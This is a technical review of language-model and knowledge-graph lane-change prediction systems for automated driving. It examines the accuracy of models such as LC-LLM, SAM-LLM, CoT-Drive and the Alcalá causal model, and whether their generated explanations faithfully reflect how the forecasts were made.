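In the worked example from Peng and colleagues, LC-LLM's thought lists the slow truck ahead and its speed, a free left front, and a vehicle ahead on the right that is also slower than the target. Its conclusion is that the target will change to the left lane to overtake. The left front evidently counts as "free" even with a faster car 26 m ahead in that lane.

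The thought omits the faster car 13 m behind in the left lane, which draws level after about 1.6 seconds. The table compares that car's position with the target's forecast path, assuming the car keeps a constant speed.

| Time | Target's sideways position | Car in the left lane, relative to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 0 | 13 m behind |
| 1 s | 0.06 m to the right | 4.6 m behind |
| 2 s | 0.24 m to the left | 3.5 m ahead |
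| 3 s | 1.49 m to the left | 11 m ahead |
| 4 s | 2.69 m to the left | 18 m ahead |

A driving instructor would probably say that the driver is waiting for the car to pass.

Research on drivers makes this reading more plausible. In *A Comprehensive Examination of Naturalistic Lane-Changes*, Lee, Olsen and Wierwille (2004) analysed 500 lane changes in detail, most of them more urgent or riskier than usual. They concluded that 95% of drivers are comfortable starting a lane change when the closing speed is below 20 feet per second (about 6 m/s) and the time to collision is at least four to six seconds. In the worked example, the closing speed is 8.3 m/s, and the time to collision would be 1.6 seconds if the target pulled out at once. Drivers in the study also checked behind them. In the three seconds before a left lane change, the probability of a glance was 0.52 for the rear-view mirror and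 0.52 for the left mirror.

Li et al. (2025) studied car drivers behind heavy vehicles using a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence building up to a threshold. They found that drivers were more likely to change lanes when they started closer to the heavy vehicle. When the follower in the target lane was farther away, the evidence built up faster and drivers changed lanes sooner. In the worked example, the truck may therefore explain why the driver wants to pull out, and the car behind on the left may explain why the driver doesn't do so straight away. LC-LLM's thought can include only the first reason, because the labelling rules contain no feature for vehicles behind.

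This interpretation of the numbers does not establish what caused the forecast. The path also has the usual shape of a lane change that begins in a second or two, and LC-LLM was trained on 48,000 left-change samples. The model may have inferred the timing from the target's movement over the previous two seconds, without using the car on the left. Running the model again with that car deleted from the prompt would help decide between these possibilities.

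Peng and colleagues came close to doing this with their invented hazards. Sixty of the scenes have a fast vehicle behind on the left, at speeds from 100 to 150 km/h and distances from 10 to 100 m. Another sixty have one behind on the right, and for these they report that LC-LLM anticipated the vehicle's higher speed and adjusted the path accordingly. If that is correct, a vehicle behind can affect the forecast even though the thought has no standard way to mention it. Researchers could measure the effect with the same scenes, for example by checking how much later the target moves over as the vehicle behind gets closer.

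### What the score of 97.2 measures

Peng and colleagues also scored LC-LLM's reasoning on 100 randomly chosen test samples, comparing each thought by hand with the one their program had written. They deducted 10 points for every notable feature that was wrong, missing or added, and 50 points for a wrong potential behaviour. LC-LLM scored 97.2. They say this confirms that their methods make such systems more transparent and reliable.

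If each thought started with 100 points, LC-LLM lost 280 points over the whole sample. That could mean 28 wrong features and no wrong behaviours, or three wrong features and five wrong behaviours, but it can't mean more than five wrong behaviours. This is a good result for reproducing the program's labels, which is what the score measures.

A large part of the loss probably comes from counting forecast errors a second time. LC-LLM predicts the wrong class in about 3% of test samples, and a thought that leads to the wrong class nearly always names the wrong behaviour as well. Three such cases among the 100 would account for 150 points, more than half of the total loss. The hindsight in the labels also affects the scoring. If LC-LLM wrote that a car would overtake a slow truck and the driver then stayed behind it, the thought would lose 50 points even if the driver had wanted to overtake and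 then changed their mind.

The scoring rule can also penalize a better explanation. In the worked example, if LC-LLM had written that a fast car was coming up on the left, it would have lost 10 points for adding a feature. If a driver was moving right to take the next exit, a thought that correctly gave this reason would have lost 50 points. Because the scorers compared LC-LLM's text only with other text, a model that made its forecast first and then learned to fill in the matching reason could score as well as one that used the reason to make its forecast.

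### Explanations written on request

Once LC-LLM is fine-tuned, users can also prompt it to explain its prediction. This explanation is separate from the thoughts, though the two are easy to confuse. Peng and colleagues did not train the model on examples of these explanations. They rely instead on the ability of language models to explain their own output, which LC-LLM would have inherited from Llama 2.

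These explanations are less constrained than the thoughts and could in principle mention any vehicle in the prompt, including one behind. But they have no reference answers, and the 97.2 figure applies only to the thoughts. In one illustrated case, also with a slow truck ahead, the explanation is that the target needs to overtake to gain speed and has an opportunity because the vehicle ahead on the left is fast. Peng and colleagues note that this fits the scene, and they take the illustrated explanations as evidence that LC-LLM has a "deep understanding of the driving scenario".

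That conclusion is too strong. An explanation that is consistent with the scene is plausible, but a language model can write a plausible explanation for a forecast it didn't make. One could check this by giving the untuned Llama 2 a scene and the answer "left" and asking it why. The untuned model was worse than random guessing at forecasting lane changes, so if its explanations were nearly as convincing as LC-LLM's, the quality of an explanation would not be evidence of understanding.

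### Motives outside the picture

Some reasons for changing lanes are missing from the data. A study by Lee and colleagues suggests how common they might be. In it, 16 commuters in Virginia each spent 20 days driving cars fitted with cameras, radar and other sensors, with no experimenter on board. Analysts watched the video and sorted all 8,667 lane changes into 11 types by apparent motive. The most common was a slow vehicle ahead, at 37%. Other types included returning to a preferred lane, entering the road, and leaving it or preparing to leave.

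Of the lane changes made because of a slow vehicle, 92% were to the left, compared with 55% of all lane changes. So a slow vehicle was the apparent motive for about 62% of left changes and only about 7% of right ones. A system that explained every left change on those roads as overtaking would therefore be right somewhat more often than not. The proportions on German motorways are probably different. The analysts judged these motives from video, though they had a much better view of the driver than a drone does. Turn signals would not have helped much, since drivers used them for only 44% of the lane changes examined in detail, and a signal doesn't show why a driver is changing lanes.

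Exits just outside the frame are a particular problem for highD because its recordings show no slip roads, so researchers often assume that drivers changed lanes by choice, usually to go faster. Wang and Gao (2025), in *Lane Change Inconsistencies in the highD Dataset*, checked this at the site that supplied 37 of the 60 recordings. They compared each vehicle's average speed in the five seconds after a lane change with its average in the second before. Drivers sped up by 0.50 m/s on average in one direction of travel but slowed down by 0.39 m/s in the other, which is unexpected if they were changing lanes to go faster. Wang and Gao suspect that there is an exit just outside the frame on that side of the road and that some of the drivers were heading for it. Lane changes also became more frequent closer to the suspected exit.

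Their further test is less convincing. When they left out changes to the right, which exiting drivers would make, the average speed loss disappeared. But drivers who move right usually join slower traffic, so leaving them out would raise the average with or without an exit. Left changes also differed between the two directions, with a gain of 0.81 m/s in one and almost none in the other, which exiting drivers can't explain. Wang and Gao suggest that the drivers who gained speed had recently joined from a slip road. highD does not disclose the exact locations of its sites, so the exit remains a reasonable hypothesis.

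If Wang and Gao are right, LC-LLM learned false reasons for some of these lane changes. A driver who slowed down and moved right to leave the motorway would get the label "Change right to the slow lane", which describes the manoeuvre but not the reason for it. If there was a slower car ahead, the label could be "Change to the right lane for overtaking", which is wrong. Adding the distance to the next exit to the prompt would let the program give leaving the motorway as a reason. The program would still have to guess which drivers intended to take the exit, and for those who changed lanes just before the recording ended, the recording wouldn't show whether they took it.

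## SAM-LLM and CoT-Drive: other ways to use a language model in forecasting

LC-LLM writes its whole forecast as text, including the reasons and the coordinates. Two later designs give the language model less to do. In SAM-LLM, the model writes four numbers, and a formula turns them into a path. In CoT-Drive, it describes the scene in words, and a separate network makes the forecast from that description and the vehicle tracks. The language model's role affects speed, accuracy and how much its text can reveal about the forecast.

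### Four numbers and a formula

*SAM-LLM* follows LC-LLM closely. It uses the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, fine-tuned on highD, and writes rule-made thoughts before its answer. It gives four future positions when it forecasts lane keeping, but for a lane change it gives the values for a formula that describes the path: the sideways displacement W, the duration D, the initial sideways speed v₀ and the change in forward speed. The reason given is that a single coordinate means little physically and small errors can build up over a series of them, whereas a formula always produces a smooth path.

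The formula is based on the sinusoidal acceleration model from transport research, which describes a complete lane change:

y(t) = Wt/D − (W/2π) sin(2πt/D).

A car that follows this curve moves sideways by W in D seconds, with no sideways speed or acceleration at either end. SAM-LLM makes its forecast when the vehicle crosses the lane boundary, so it needs only the second half of the manoeuvre. Its developers therefore use a modified formula:

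y(t) = v₀t + ((W − 2v₀D)/π) sin(πt/2D).

They give typical values of 3.5 to 4.0 m for W and 3 to 6 s for D. With W = 3.6 m, D = 4 s and v₀ = 1 m/s, the formula becomes y(t) = t − 1.40 sin(πt/8).

| Time after crossing | Distance past the line | Sideways speed | Sideways acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 0.45 m/s | 0 m/s² |
| 1 s | 0.46 m | 0.49 m/s | 0.08 m/s² |
| 2 s | 1.01 m | 0.61 m/s | 0.15 m/s² |
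| 3 s | 1.71 m | 0.79 m/s | 0.20 m/s² |
| 4 s | 2.60 m | 1.00 m/s | 0.22 m/s² |

In a lane 3.6 m wide, the centre is 1.8 m past the line. The car reaches it after about three seconds, but a second later it is 0.8 m past the centre and still gaining sideways speed, which is not how real lane changes end.

The paper states that the sideways acceleration is zero at the start and at the end. Differentiating the formula twice gives

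y″(t) = −(π(W − 2v₀D)/4D²) sin(πt/2D),

which is zero at t = 0 but generally not at t = D. The first derivative reveals another problem. The speed at t = 0 is W/2D whatever the value of v₀, and v₀ turns out to be the speed at t = D, so the "initial" sideways speed is really the final one. Both stated conditions hold only if v₀ = W/2D. The sine term then vanishes, and the car drifts across in a straight line at constant speed.

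SAM-LLM's sideways forecasts are nevertheless accurate. After four seconds the error is 0.37 m for left changes and 0.35 m for right ones, slightly better than the 0.39 m and 0.38 m of an LC-LLM baseline that outputs four positions. The printed formula may contain a mistake that the software does not, or the fitting may have hidden the problem. The developers made the training answers by choosing the parameters that best matched each recorded path, and a flexible curve can match a path even when its parameters don't mean what their names suggest. For example, v₀ = 0, D = 3 s and W = 5.65 m give a realistic path that settles 1.8 m past the line, but no car in that scene moves 5.65 m sideways. A misprint is more likely, because that value is also well outside the typical range for W.

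This matters because the paper's claim of interpretability depends largely on each parameter having a clear physical meaning. Even with a correct formula, the parameters describe only the manoeuvre. A duration of four seconds doesn't explain why the driver is changing lanes or why the model predicted it. Only the generated thoughts can give a reason, and they have the same limits as LC-LLM's.

The formula for forward motion, in which speed changes at a constant rate, seems to have reduced accuracy somewhat. After four seconds, the lengthwise error for right lane changes is 2.46 m, compared with 1.80 m for the four-position baseline.

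### A forecast made at the line

*SAM-LLM* reports an accuracy of 98.73% on 2,766 test samples and calls this state of the art. A program that always answered "keep" would score 66.4%, because that share of the samples is lane keeping. The class-by-class figures imply 35 mistakes, one more than an LC-LLM baseline that writes 20 positions, so the new output format did not improve classification.

The high score is largely due to when the forecast is made. In the worked example from Peng and colleagues, the target vehicle crosses the line about 3.3 seconds into the forecast path, when it is moving sideways at about 1.2 m/s. By then a simple rule based on position and sideways speed should identify most lane changes, so the task is closer to detection than to early warning. *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* warns that a model that recognises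 lane changes only at the boundary may be of limited use for planning or avoiding collisions. SAM-LLM's problem statement allows for a gap between the last observation and the start of the forecast period, but the paper gives no scores for different gaps. The forecast path is still useful because it indicates how soon the lane change will be over, which matters for a car behind.

Each prediction takes 747 ms, compared with 916 ms for the four-position baseline and 1,628 ms for the 20-position one. The difference between the baselines implies that each extra position adds about 45 ms. Four positions would then take only about 180 of the 916 ms, and much of the rest is probably spent generating the thoughts. Shortening the path further would therefore save little time, and dropping the thoughts to save more would remove the explanation. In 747 ms, a car drifting sideways at 1.2 m/s moves another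 0.9 m, which is half the distance from the line to the centre of its new lane.

### CoT-Drive: describing the scene for another network

*CoT-Drive* (Liao, Kong and colleagues, 2025; journal version 2026) uses a large model, GPT-4 Turbo, only to prepare training data. GPT-4 Turbo can describe traffic in detail, but a car that relied on it would need a fast, secure connection, and every request would cost money.

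GPT-4 Turbo, the "teacher", receives the positions, speeds and headings of the road users and answers four prompts in sequence. It summarises the scene, works out how the road users affect one another, assesses the collision risk and predicts the target's next manoeuvre, with a justification and future coordinates. LC-LLM's labelling program, by contrast, started from the known outcome. Liao and colleagues checked the texts by hand and compared them with traffic rules. The resulting datasets cover 6,606 motorway scenes and 5,431 urban ones.

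They then trained a "student", a version of Qwen 1.5 with 0.62 billion weights, to write similar descriptions. This is knowledge distillation, which Peng and colleagues suggested as a way to speed up LC-LLM. The student's texts scored 0.97 for motorways and 0.94 for cities on BERTScore, which measures how closely the words of two texts match in meaning. As with the score for LC-LLM's thoughts, any mistakes the student copied would count as correct.

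On the road, only the student writes descriptions. Another small language model converts each description into numerical features, and other parts of the network extract features from the vehicle tracks. The forecaster combines the two and assigns a probability to each manoeuvre M, such as moving left while accelerating, and a range of paths to each one:

P(path | tracks) = Σ P(path | M, tracks) × P(M | tracks),

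where the sum runs over all the manoeuvres. The tracks can therefore influence the forecast without passing through the text. If the description predicts overtaking while the tracks suggest that the car will stay in its lane, nothing forces the forecaster to follow the description. In LC-LLM, by contrast, the named behaviour practically settles the class. CoT-Drive's description may be a good account of the scene and still have little to do with a particular forecast.

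CoT-Drive's forecasts are accurate. Liao and colleagues report root mean square errors averaged over horizons of one to five seconds. On NGSIM, the error is 1.53 m, compared with 1.74 m for the best earlier model they list. On highD, it is 0.30 m, half the earlier model's 0.60 m, although the text of the paper gives the average improvement as only 23%. The other two datasets cover urban traffic. On ApolloScape, the improvement is about 5%. On nuScenes, CoT-Drive beats the listed models that don't use maps, but two that use them have a lower average error. It also fails in some unusual situations, including U-turns, reverse parking and cars starting from a standstill.

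Some of the ablations suggest that the text matters. Using a language model without distillation raised the NGSIM error from 1.53 to 1.97 m, which is worse than several of the models with no language component. However, this compares good descriptions with poor ones, and a poor description may be worse than none. The paper also shows a few selected scenes in which a version with no language component misses lane changes that CoT-Drive predicts, but these can't establish the average benefit.

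Another ablation varied how GPT-4 Turbo produced the training texts. Without the step-by-step prompts, the weighted average error on ApolloScape rose from 1.096 to 1.187 m, above the 1.154 m of the best earlier model. Liao and colleagues found that the smallest student, GPT-Neo, struggled to write meaningful descriptions. Yet when it was trained on texts from the step-by-step prompts, the error was 1.155 m, lower than with any of the three larger students trained on texts from the simpler prompts. Some of the benefit may therefore come from something other than a sound account of the scene. For example, the descriptions include a predicted manoeuvre, so the forecaster may partly be using the student as a second predictor.

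Because the text is separate from the forecaster, a researcher could easily test how much the description contributes by swapping in one from a different scene and leaving the tracks unchanged. If the forecast hardly changed, the description could not have contributed much to it. Changing only the stated risk, or only the predicted manoeuvre, would show which part affected the forecast.

CoT-Drive is much faster than the versions with larger language models. For 12 road users on nuScenes it takes 76 ms, while a version with a 13-billion-weight model takes 1,547 ms and is hardly more accurate. The timings on NGSIM are harder to interpret, because Liao and colleagues report 0.29 seconds for 1,280 samples but elsewhere report 0.17 seconds for writing 16 descriptions. At that rate, 1,280 descriptions would take nearly 14 seconds, so the 0.29 seconds probably excludes the time spent writing them.

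### Interactions in city traffic

On a motorway, a forecaster can learn a lot from the nearest few vehicles, but at a city junction, a stop sign or traffic light may make a driver give way to a car that is still far off. *WOMD-Reasoning* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset to teach language models about such cases. It contains about three million questions and answers on 63,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. About 409,000 of the questions and answers concern interactions between road users or the intentions of the ego vehicle.

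A program first turns the tracks and the map into sentences describing details such as the ego vehicle's lane, its speed and the colour of its traffic light. GPT-4 then writes the questions and answers, starting with facts about the road and the vehicles. For each interaction, it follows instructions to check, in order, whether traffic rules govern two nearby vehicles, whether a vehicle and a pedestrian are in conflict, and whether the scene fits a pattern such as overtaking or following. In one answer, it predicts that a car will yield to the ego vehicle because the car is at a stop sign and the ego vehicle has none. The answer about the ego vehicle's intention combines all of that vehicle's interactions.

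The sentences given to GPT-4 also describe where the vehicles will be three seconds later. Li and colleagues instructed it to ignore this information in the factual answers but to use it for interactions and intentions. An answer that a car "will yield" therefore reads like a forecast, although GPT-4 was given the car's later position. These reasons are hindsight labels, as LC-LLM's are, but some are easier to check. If the record shows a red light and the car stops at it, the light is very probably the reason. An explanation for overtaking still involves a guess about the driver.

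Four people checked 1,610 answers and judged 92.0% of them correct, including 91.0% of those about interactions and 87.5% of those about intentions. The checkers had no record of what any driver wanted, so their judgments show only that the answers about motives are plausible.

Li and colleagues used the dataset to fine-tune Motion-LLaVA, a model with about 7 billion weights that takes vehicle tracks and questions as input. Its answers to numerical questions were within the 1 m tolerance only 56.2% of the time, so some of its reasons may rest on wrong distances. They then fed its answers about interactions to MultiPath++, a trajectory forecaster. MultiPath++ proposes six paths, and the usual measure of error is how far the best one ends from the vehicle's true position. Adding the answers reduced this error by about 7%, from 1.27 to 1.18. Motion-LLaVA did not see the future positions when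 it wrote these answers. The gain shows that the answers contained useful information, but the combined system also had two more large networks, one to write the answers and one to encode them.

### Does the language model improve accuracy?

Recent predictors without a language model reach similar scores. *KnowLCP* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses two transformers, one for the lane-change class and one for the path, and supplies driving knowledge as equations. Its risk measures include the time to collision, how long that time has been below 2.5 seconds, and how far below it has fallen. On highD, precision and recall are between 97.3% and 97.8% for lane changes in both directions. Without the risk measures, they fall by about five or six percentage points.

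The model in *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* calculates whether the gap in the next lane will last long enough for the target to complete a lane change. It also accounts for vehicles approaching from behind in that lane, which LC-LLM's labelling rules leave out. On exiD, which includes slip roads, its macro F1 is 93.9%, 90.7% and 85.3% at horizons of one, two and three seconds. At three seconds, removing the measures of whether a lane change is feasible lowers the score by 2.7 points, more than removing any other group of inputs. An explanation could use these quantities, since the model receives them as input, but someone would still have to test which ones drove a particular forecast.

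The following scores all come from highD, but they answer different questions.

| Predictor | Language model? | Score | When it makes the forecast | Test samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC-LLM | Yes | Macro F1 97.1% | Up to 4 s before the vehicle crosses the line | Last ten recordings, equal classes |
| *SAM-LLM* | Yes | Accuracy 98.7% | As the vehicle crosses the line | 66% lane keeping |
| Lu and colleagues | No | Precision and recall 97–98% for lane changes | Possibly 1 s after the manoeuvre starts | 15% of all samples |
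| *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* | No | Macro F1 95.1%, 92.6% and 88.7% | 1, 2 and 3 s before the manoeuvre starts | Two separate locations, mostly lane keeping |

The time given for KnowLCP is an inference. Lu and colleagues define a lane-change sample as the two seconds before the manoeuvre starts and the four seconds after, and they use three seconds of history to forecast the next three. If these two periods fill the six-second sample exactly, the model makes its forecast one second into the manoeuvre, when the car is already moving over.

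The physics-informed model's task is harder because its horizons are measured back from the start of the manoeuvre. In the worked example from Peng and colleagues, the manoeuvre starts about 1.3 seconds before the crossing, so a forecast made three seconds before the start would come more than four seconds before the crossing. The model is also tested at separate locations, so it cannot benefit from familiar roads. Lu and colleagues report only the proportions of their split, so samples from the same recording, or even the same vehicle, may appear in both training and testing.

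Class balance also affects accuracy. The physics-informed model's accuracy on highD at three seconds is 99.2%, higher than SAM-LLM's, because most of its test set is lane keeping. Its F1 is only 82.5% for left lane changes and 84.0% for right ones.

Trajectory errors are no easier to compare. Two of the papers use an earlier forecaster, BAT, as a baseline on NGSIM. Liao and colleagues list its error at three seconds as 1.54 m. Lu and colleagues, who also forecast three seconds ahead, list 3.62 m for lane keeping and 4.62 m for lane changes. BAT's error is therefore more than twice as large in one paper as in the other, and this difference is larger than most of the improvements that either paper reports.

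These results show that a predictor can be highly accurate without a language model. Testing whether adding one helps requires a comparison on the same recordings, with the same forecast times and inputs. Researchers could train one forecaster with the text, one without it, one with the text shuffled between scenes and one with hand-built measures of risk and gaps instead of the text. Li and colleagues shuffled answers in this way to check their text scores, but didn't report doing so for the trajectory forecasts. City junctions would be a good place to start, because traffic rules matter more there and the recent motion of nearby vehicles may be less useful for predicting what a driver will do.

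## The Alcalá systems: explanations built from a knowledge graph or a causal model

LC-LLM writes its reason and its forecast in one stream of text, so nobody can check the reason against a separate calculation. A research group at the University of Alcalá in Spain forecasts with a calculation that people can inspect, and tries to draw its explanations from that calculation. Its first design, from 2023, combines a knowledge graph with Bayes' rule. In 2024 the group added GPT-4 to phrase the explanations, and in June 2026 it presented a causal model that traces its explanations through a graph of causes.

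### Measurements become words

Manzour, Ballardini and colleagues (2023), in *Vehicle Lane Change Prediction based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings and Bayesian Inference*, use seven inputs. Two are the target vehicle's sideways speed and sideways acceleration. The other five are times to collision with its neighbours: the vehicles ahead in its own lane and in the lanes on either side, and the vehicles behind in those side lanes. Time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to meet if both kept their present speeds. For a vehicle ahead at distance d,

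time to collision = d / (v_target − v_ahead).

For a vehicle behind, the closing speed is v_behind − v_target. A negative value means that the gap is growing.

*A Semantic Knowledge Graph Construction Pipeline for Vehicle Intention Prediction in nuScenes* (Nowara, Manzour and Elias, 2026) gives an example in which a car is 19.0 m ahead of the ego vehicle and the gap is closing at 6.4 m/s, so the time to collision is 2.97 seconds. Over the next second and a half, the closing speed drops almost to zero. The time to collision rises to 3.88 and then 6.27 seconds, and in the last frame the program assigns no risk, although the car is only 15.6 m away. Time to collision depends on how fast the gap is closing as well as on its size, so a driver who follows very closely at the same speed as the car ahead doesn't register as a risk.

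Both systems convert these numbers into words. In the knowledge-graph system, a time to collision of up to four seconds is "high risk", four to ten seconds is "medium risk", and anything else is "low risk". Manzour and colleagues took these limits from earlier safety research, which found that drivers behave too inconsistently for any definitive threshold. The 2026 causal model raises the upper limit from ten seconds to 15, so it rates a value of 12 seconds as medium risk instead of low.

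The choice affects the explanations. In LC-LLM's worked example, the target is 21 m behind a truck and closing at little more than 1 m/s, which gives a time to collision of about 19 seconds. Both sets of limits class the truck as no risk, so the input no longer contains the obvious reason for overtaking. The fast car behind on the left, which is missing from LC-LLM's thought, has a time to collision of 1.6 seconds and would appear as "high risk".

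### How the graph produces a forecast

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as "vehicle 638, intention is, left lane change". A method called TransE gives each subject, relation and object a list of 100 numbers. Training adjusts these lists so that, for a true triple, the subject's numbers plus the relation's numbers come close to the object's. The closer they come, the more probable the triple is.

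Bayes' rule combines the probabilities. For a manoeuvre h and pieces of evidence e₁ to eₙ,

P(h | e) = P(h) × P(e₁ | h) × … × P(eₙ | h) / P(e).

The system calculates this for a left change, a right change and lane keeping, and forecasts the manoeuvre with the highest result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "high risk ahead" has a probability of 0.30 given a left change and 0.05 given lane keeping, while "moving straight" has probabilities of 0.50 and 0.95. The risk ahead is six times as probable given a left change, and the straight motion is about twice as probable given lane keeping. If the two manoeuvres were equally likely beforehand, the left change is now about three times as likely as lane keeping, because of the risk ahead. *Explainable Lane Change Prediction for Near-Crash Scenarios Using Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Manzour, Ballardini and colleagues, 2025) identifies the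 main factor behind a forecast by this kind of comparison. Such an explanation is faithful to the Bayesian step because it cites the numbers that determined the forecast.

The multiplication assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once the manoeuvre is known. This is doubtful because the 2025 version's 12 inputs include both the time to collision and the time headway (the gap in seconds of travel) to the vehicle ahead, so the same slow truck can be counted as evidence twice.

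The probabilities are also less transparent than they look. The first graph has 353,736 triples for 39,304 training and validation samples, exactly nine per sample. These are the seven inputs, the intention and a link to a general "vehicle" entry. No triple joins "high risk ahead" directly to "left lane change", so the system infers the probability connecting them from the learned lists of numbers. An engineer can read the probability but can't easily find out why it has that value. Counting how many of the left-changing vehicles had a high risk ahead would be simpler and easier to check.

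A plain decision tree does nearly as well as the graph. *RAG-based Explainable Prediction of Road Users Behaviors for Automated Driving* (Manzour Hussien, Melo and colleagues, 2024) reports macro F1 scores of 93.6% for the graph and 91.8% for the tree three seconds before the crossing. At four seconds, the scores are 66.5% and 59.6%. The graph is more accurate, but the tree is simpler to explain because its explanation is just the series of yes-or-no questions that led to its answer.

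### GPT-4 explains a forecast it did not make

The 2024 system uses the graph and Bayes' rule to forecast the manoeuvre, and GPT-4 only to explain it. GPT-4's prompt contains the input words and the forecast manoeuvre, with an instruction to justify that manoeuvre in at most 75 words. A search program also adds stored scenes that resemble the present one (retrieval-augmented generation). GPT-4 cannot change the forecast. It also doesn't receive the probabilities from the Bayesian calculation, so it has to choose plausible reasons without information about which input affected the forecast most.

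Manzour Hussien and colleagues show two narrations from the same scene. Six seconds before the target vehicle changes to the left lane, the system predicts that it will stay in its lane. The risk is medium ahead and high behind on the left. GPT-4 sensibly cites the vehicle behind on the left as a reason not to move left. It then adds that the medium risk ahead is "disfavoring a right lane change", which doesn't follow, because a slow vehicle ahead is a reason to leave the lane and both risks on the right are low.

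Two seconds later, the risk from behind on the left has dropped to low and the forecast has switched to a left lane change. According to the scene description, no other input has changed, so this drop must have caused the switch. But GPT-4 writes that the vehicle moved "because of the medium risk posed by the vehicle directly ahead", a risk that was just as high when the forecast was lane keeping. It mentions the safer left lane only as a supporting point. The narration plausibly explains why a driver would overtake, but it emphasizes the wrong factor for anyone asking why the forecast changed.

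The prompts can make explanations sound more reliable than they are. For a companion system that forecasts whether pedestrians will cross, the instructions forbid conditional words such as "may", so a forecast that was nearly a tie is explained as firmly as a clear one. A later prompt includes a complete sample answer. Sotelo (2026), in *The Use of Contextual Reasoning for Road Users' Behaviour Prediction*, a keynote talk by a member of the group, demonstrates this prompt on a query with the same seven input states and the same forecast as the sample. The response nearly paraphrases the sample answer, so the demonstration can't show how the language model handles an unfamiliar scene. It would be safer to give GPT-4 the weight of each input and have it describe only the inputs with the largest weights, because a program could then check that it had done so.

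### Near-crashes

highD contains few dangerous lane changes, so the group rebuilt 50 of them in CARLA, a driving simulator, using videos of real accidents and near misses as models. Trained on both sources, the 12-input version scored an F1 of 91.5% on the dangerous changes over the last four seconds. Trained on highD alone, it scored 50.7%, and only 21.9% for changes three to four seconds away.

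The drop is evidence against the argument Manzour and colleagues made in 2023 that describing a scene in words would let predictions generalise across road environments. "High risk ahead" has the same definition in both datasets, but what drivers do next evidently differs. The improvement after retraining is hard to interpret because one team built all 50 scenes, and every scene ends in a lane change, so none shows a driver in similar danger who brakes and stays in lane.

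The forecasts can still be useful to a planner. Manzour, Elias and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the predictor on real hardware, with an ego vehicle that brakes in response. In simulation, Manzour, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction*, compared it with a system that reacts only once the target has entered the ego vehicle's lane. The reactive system started braking 0.97 seconds before a collision. With the forecast, the ego vehicle started braking about 3.5 seconds before the time of that collision and avoided it. They ran each configuration three times and report one representative run, so the result doesn't show how many crashes the system would prevent. The planner used the forecast lane but not the explanation.

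### A graph of causes

The 2026 causal model drops the assumption that every input bears on the manoeuvre separately. It uses arrows from cause to effect to link 47 variables, including speeds, gaps, traffic density, the speed limit and whether it is rush hour. Each variable has a word as its value.

Experts first rule out causal arrows that make no sense. The manoeuvre lies in the future, so it can't cause any present measurement, and time to collision can't cause the gap from which it is calculated. The experts use a language model to help review these decisions. For example, Manzour and colleagues asked it whether rush hour causes dense traffic or the reverse. The model's answer, that rush hour is the cause, supported their decision to block the arrow from dense traffic to rush hour. The experts made the final decisions, and the language model is not used in forecasting.

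An existing method, DECI (Deep End-to-end Causal Inference), then uses the highD data to select arrows from those still allowed. It also trains neural networks to estimate the probability of each variable's states from the variables with arrows pointing to it. The manoeuvre is one of the variables, so the same model also forecasts it.

The table shows macro F1 scores, in per cent, by time before the vehicle reaches the lane marking. The first row shows scores at exactly one, two, three and four seconds before the crossing, the earliest moment in each interval.

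| System | 0–1 s | 1–2 s | 2–3 s | 3–4 s | 4–5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First knowledge graph | 97.9 | 98.0 | 93.6 | 66.5 | – |
| 12-input version, highD only | 95.5 | 95.8 | 92.4 | 76.0 | – |
| Causal model | 96.3 | 96.0 | 95.4 | 89.3 | 80.9 |
| LC-LLM | 98.5 | 98.9 | 98.1 | 93.0 | – |

The causal paper gives 98.1% for the 12-input version at two to three seconds, but that system's own paper reports 92.4%. The causal model is clearly better than its predecessors at long range, though it has many more inputs and its test set is balanced across classes. It scores a few points below LC-LLM.

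### Effects and refutation tests

To measure how much a variable matters, Manzour and colleagues set it to one state and then another inside the model, and compare the resulting probabilities:

effect = P(manoeuvre | do(X = x′)) − P(manoeuvre | do(X = x)).

The "do" marks an intervention. Dense traffic might influence both the time to collision and the manoeuvre, so merely observing vehicles with a short time to collision would mix the effect of the short time with the effect of the traffic. The calculation adjusts for such shared causes if the graph contains them.

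They then ran three refutation tests on five of the effects. The first replaces the variable with random values, which should reduce the effect to zero. The second adds a random variable as a pretend shared cause, and the third uses only 80% of the data. Neither should change the effect much.

| Change | Effect on probability of a lane change | Random replacement | Random shared cause | 80% of data |
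|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways speed: centred to moving right | +0.498 | −0.001 | +0.501 | +0.505 |
| Sideways acceleration: neutral to strong right | +0.488 | −0.002 | +0.482 | +0.486 |
| Speed relative to vehicle alongside on right: much faster to similar | −0.452 | −0.001 | −0.458 | −0.455 |
| Time to collision ahead: diverging fast to critical | +0.451 | +0.002 | +0.455 | +0.445 |
| Speed relative to vehicle ahead: similar to much faster | +0.379 | 0.000 | +0.377 | +0.370 |

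All five effects pass these tests, but an association that isn't causal could pass them too. If the data included turn signals, for example, a flashing signal would be strongly associated with lane changes. That association would vanish under random replacement and survive the other two tests, even though switching on a driver's signal would not make them change lanes. The 80% test is particularly weak if it drops individual frames at random, because the 400,000 lane-change frames come from at most about 11,000 lane changes, and near-copies of the dropped frames would remain. The tests also treat left and right changes as one outcome, so they can't check why a vehicle went left and not right.

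The two largest effects, those of sideways speed and acceleration, have the same problem as the turn signal, since sideways movement is a sign of a lane change rather than a reason for one. To examine this, Manzour and colleagues trained another model on the five seconds before any sideways motion developed. The two effects were about 0.07 to 0.09 in this model, compared with about 0.4 to 0.6 in the main model. Removing both variables lowered the F1 score only from 78.5% to 78.1% in the last second before the motion began.

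They take this as confirmation that the effect estimates are meaningful. The check is fair but lenient, because variables that barely change before the motion begins can't help the forecast much. The 78% score is more interesting because it shows that a model can forecast lane changes fairly well without any sideways cue. The score is still about 72% seven to eight seconds before the motion begins. This slow decline suggests that the model relies partly on lasting conditions, such as which lane the vehicle is in, and not only on a gap that has just opened or a truck that has just slowed.

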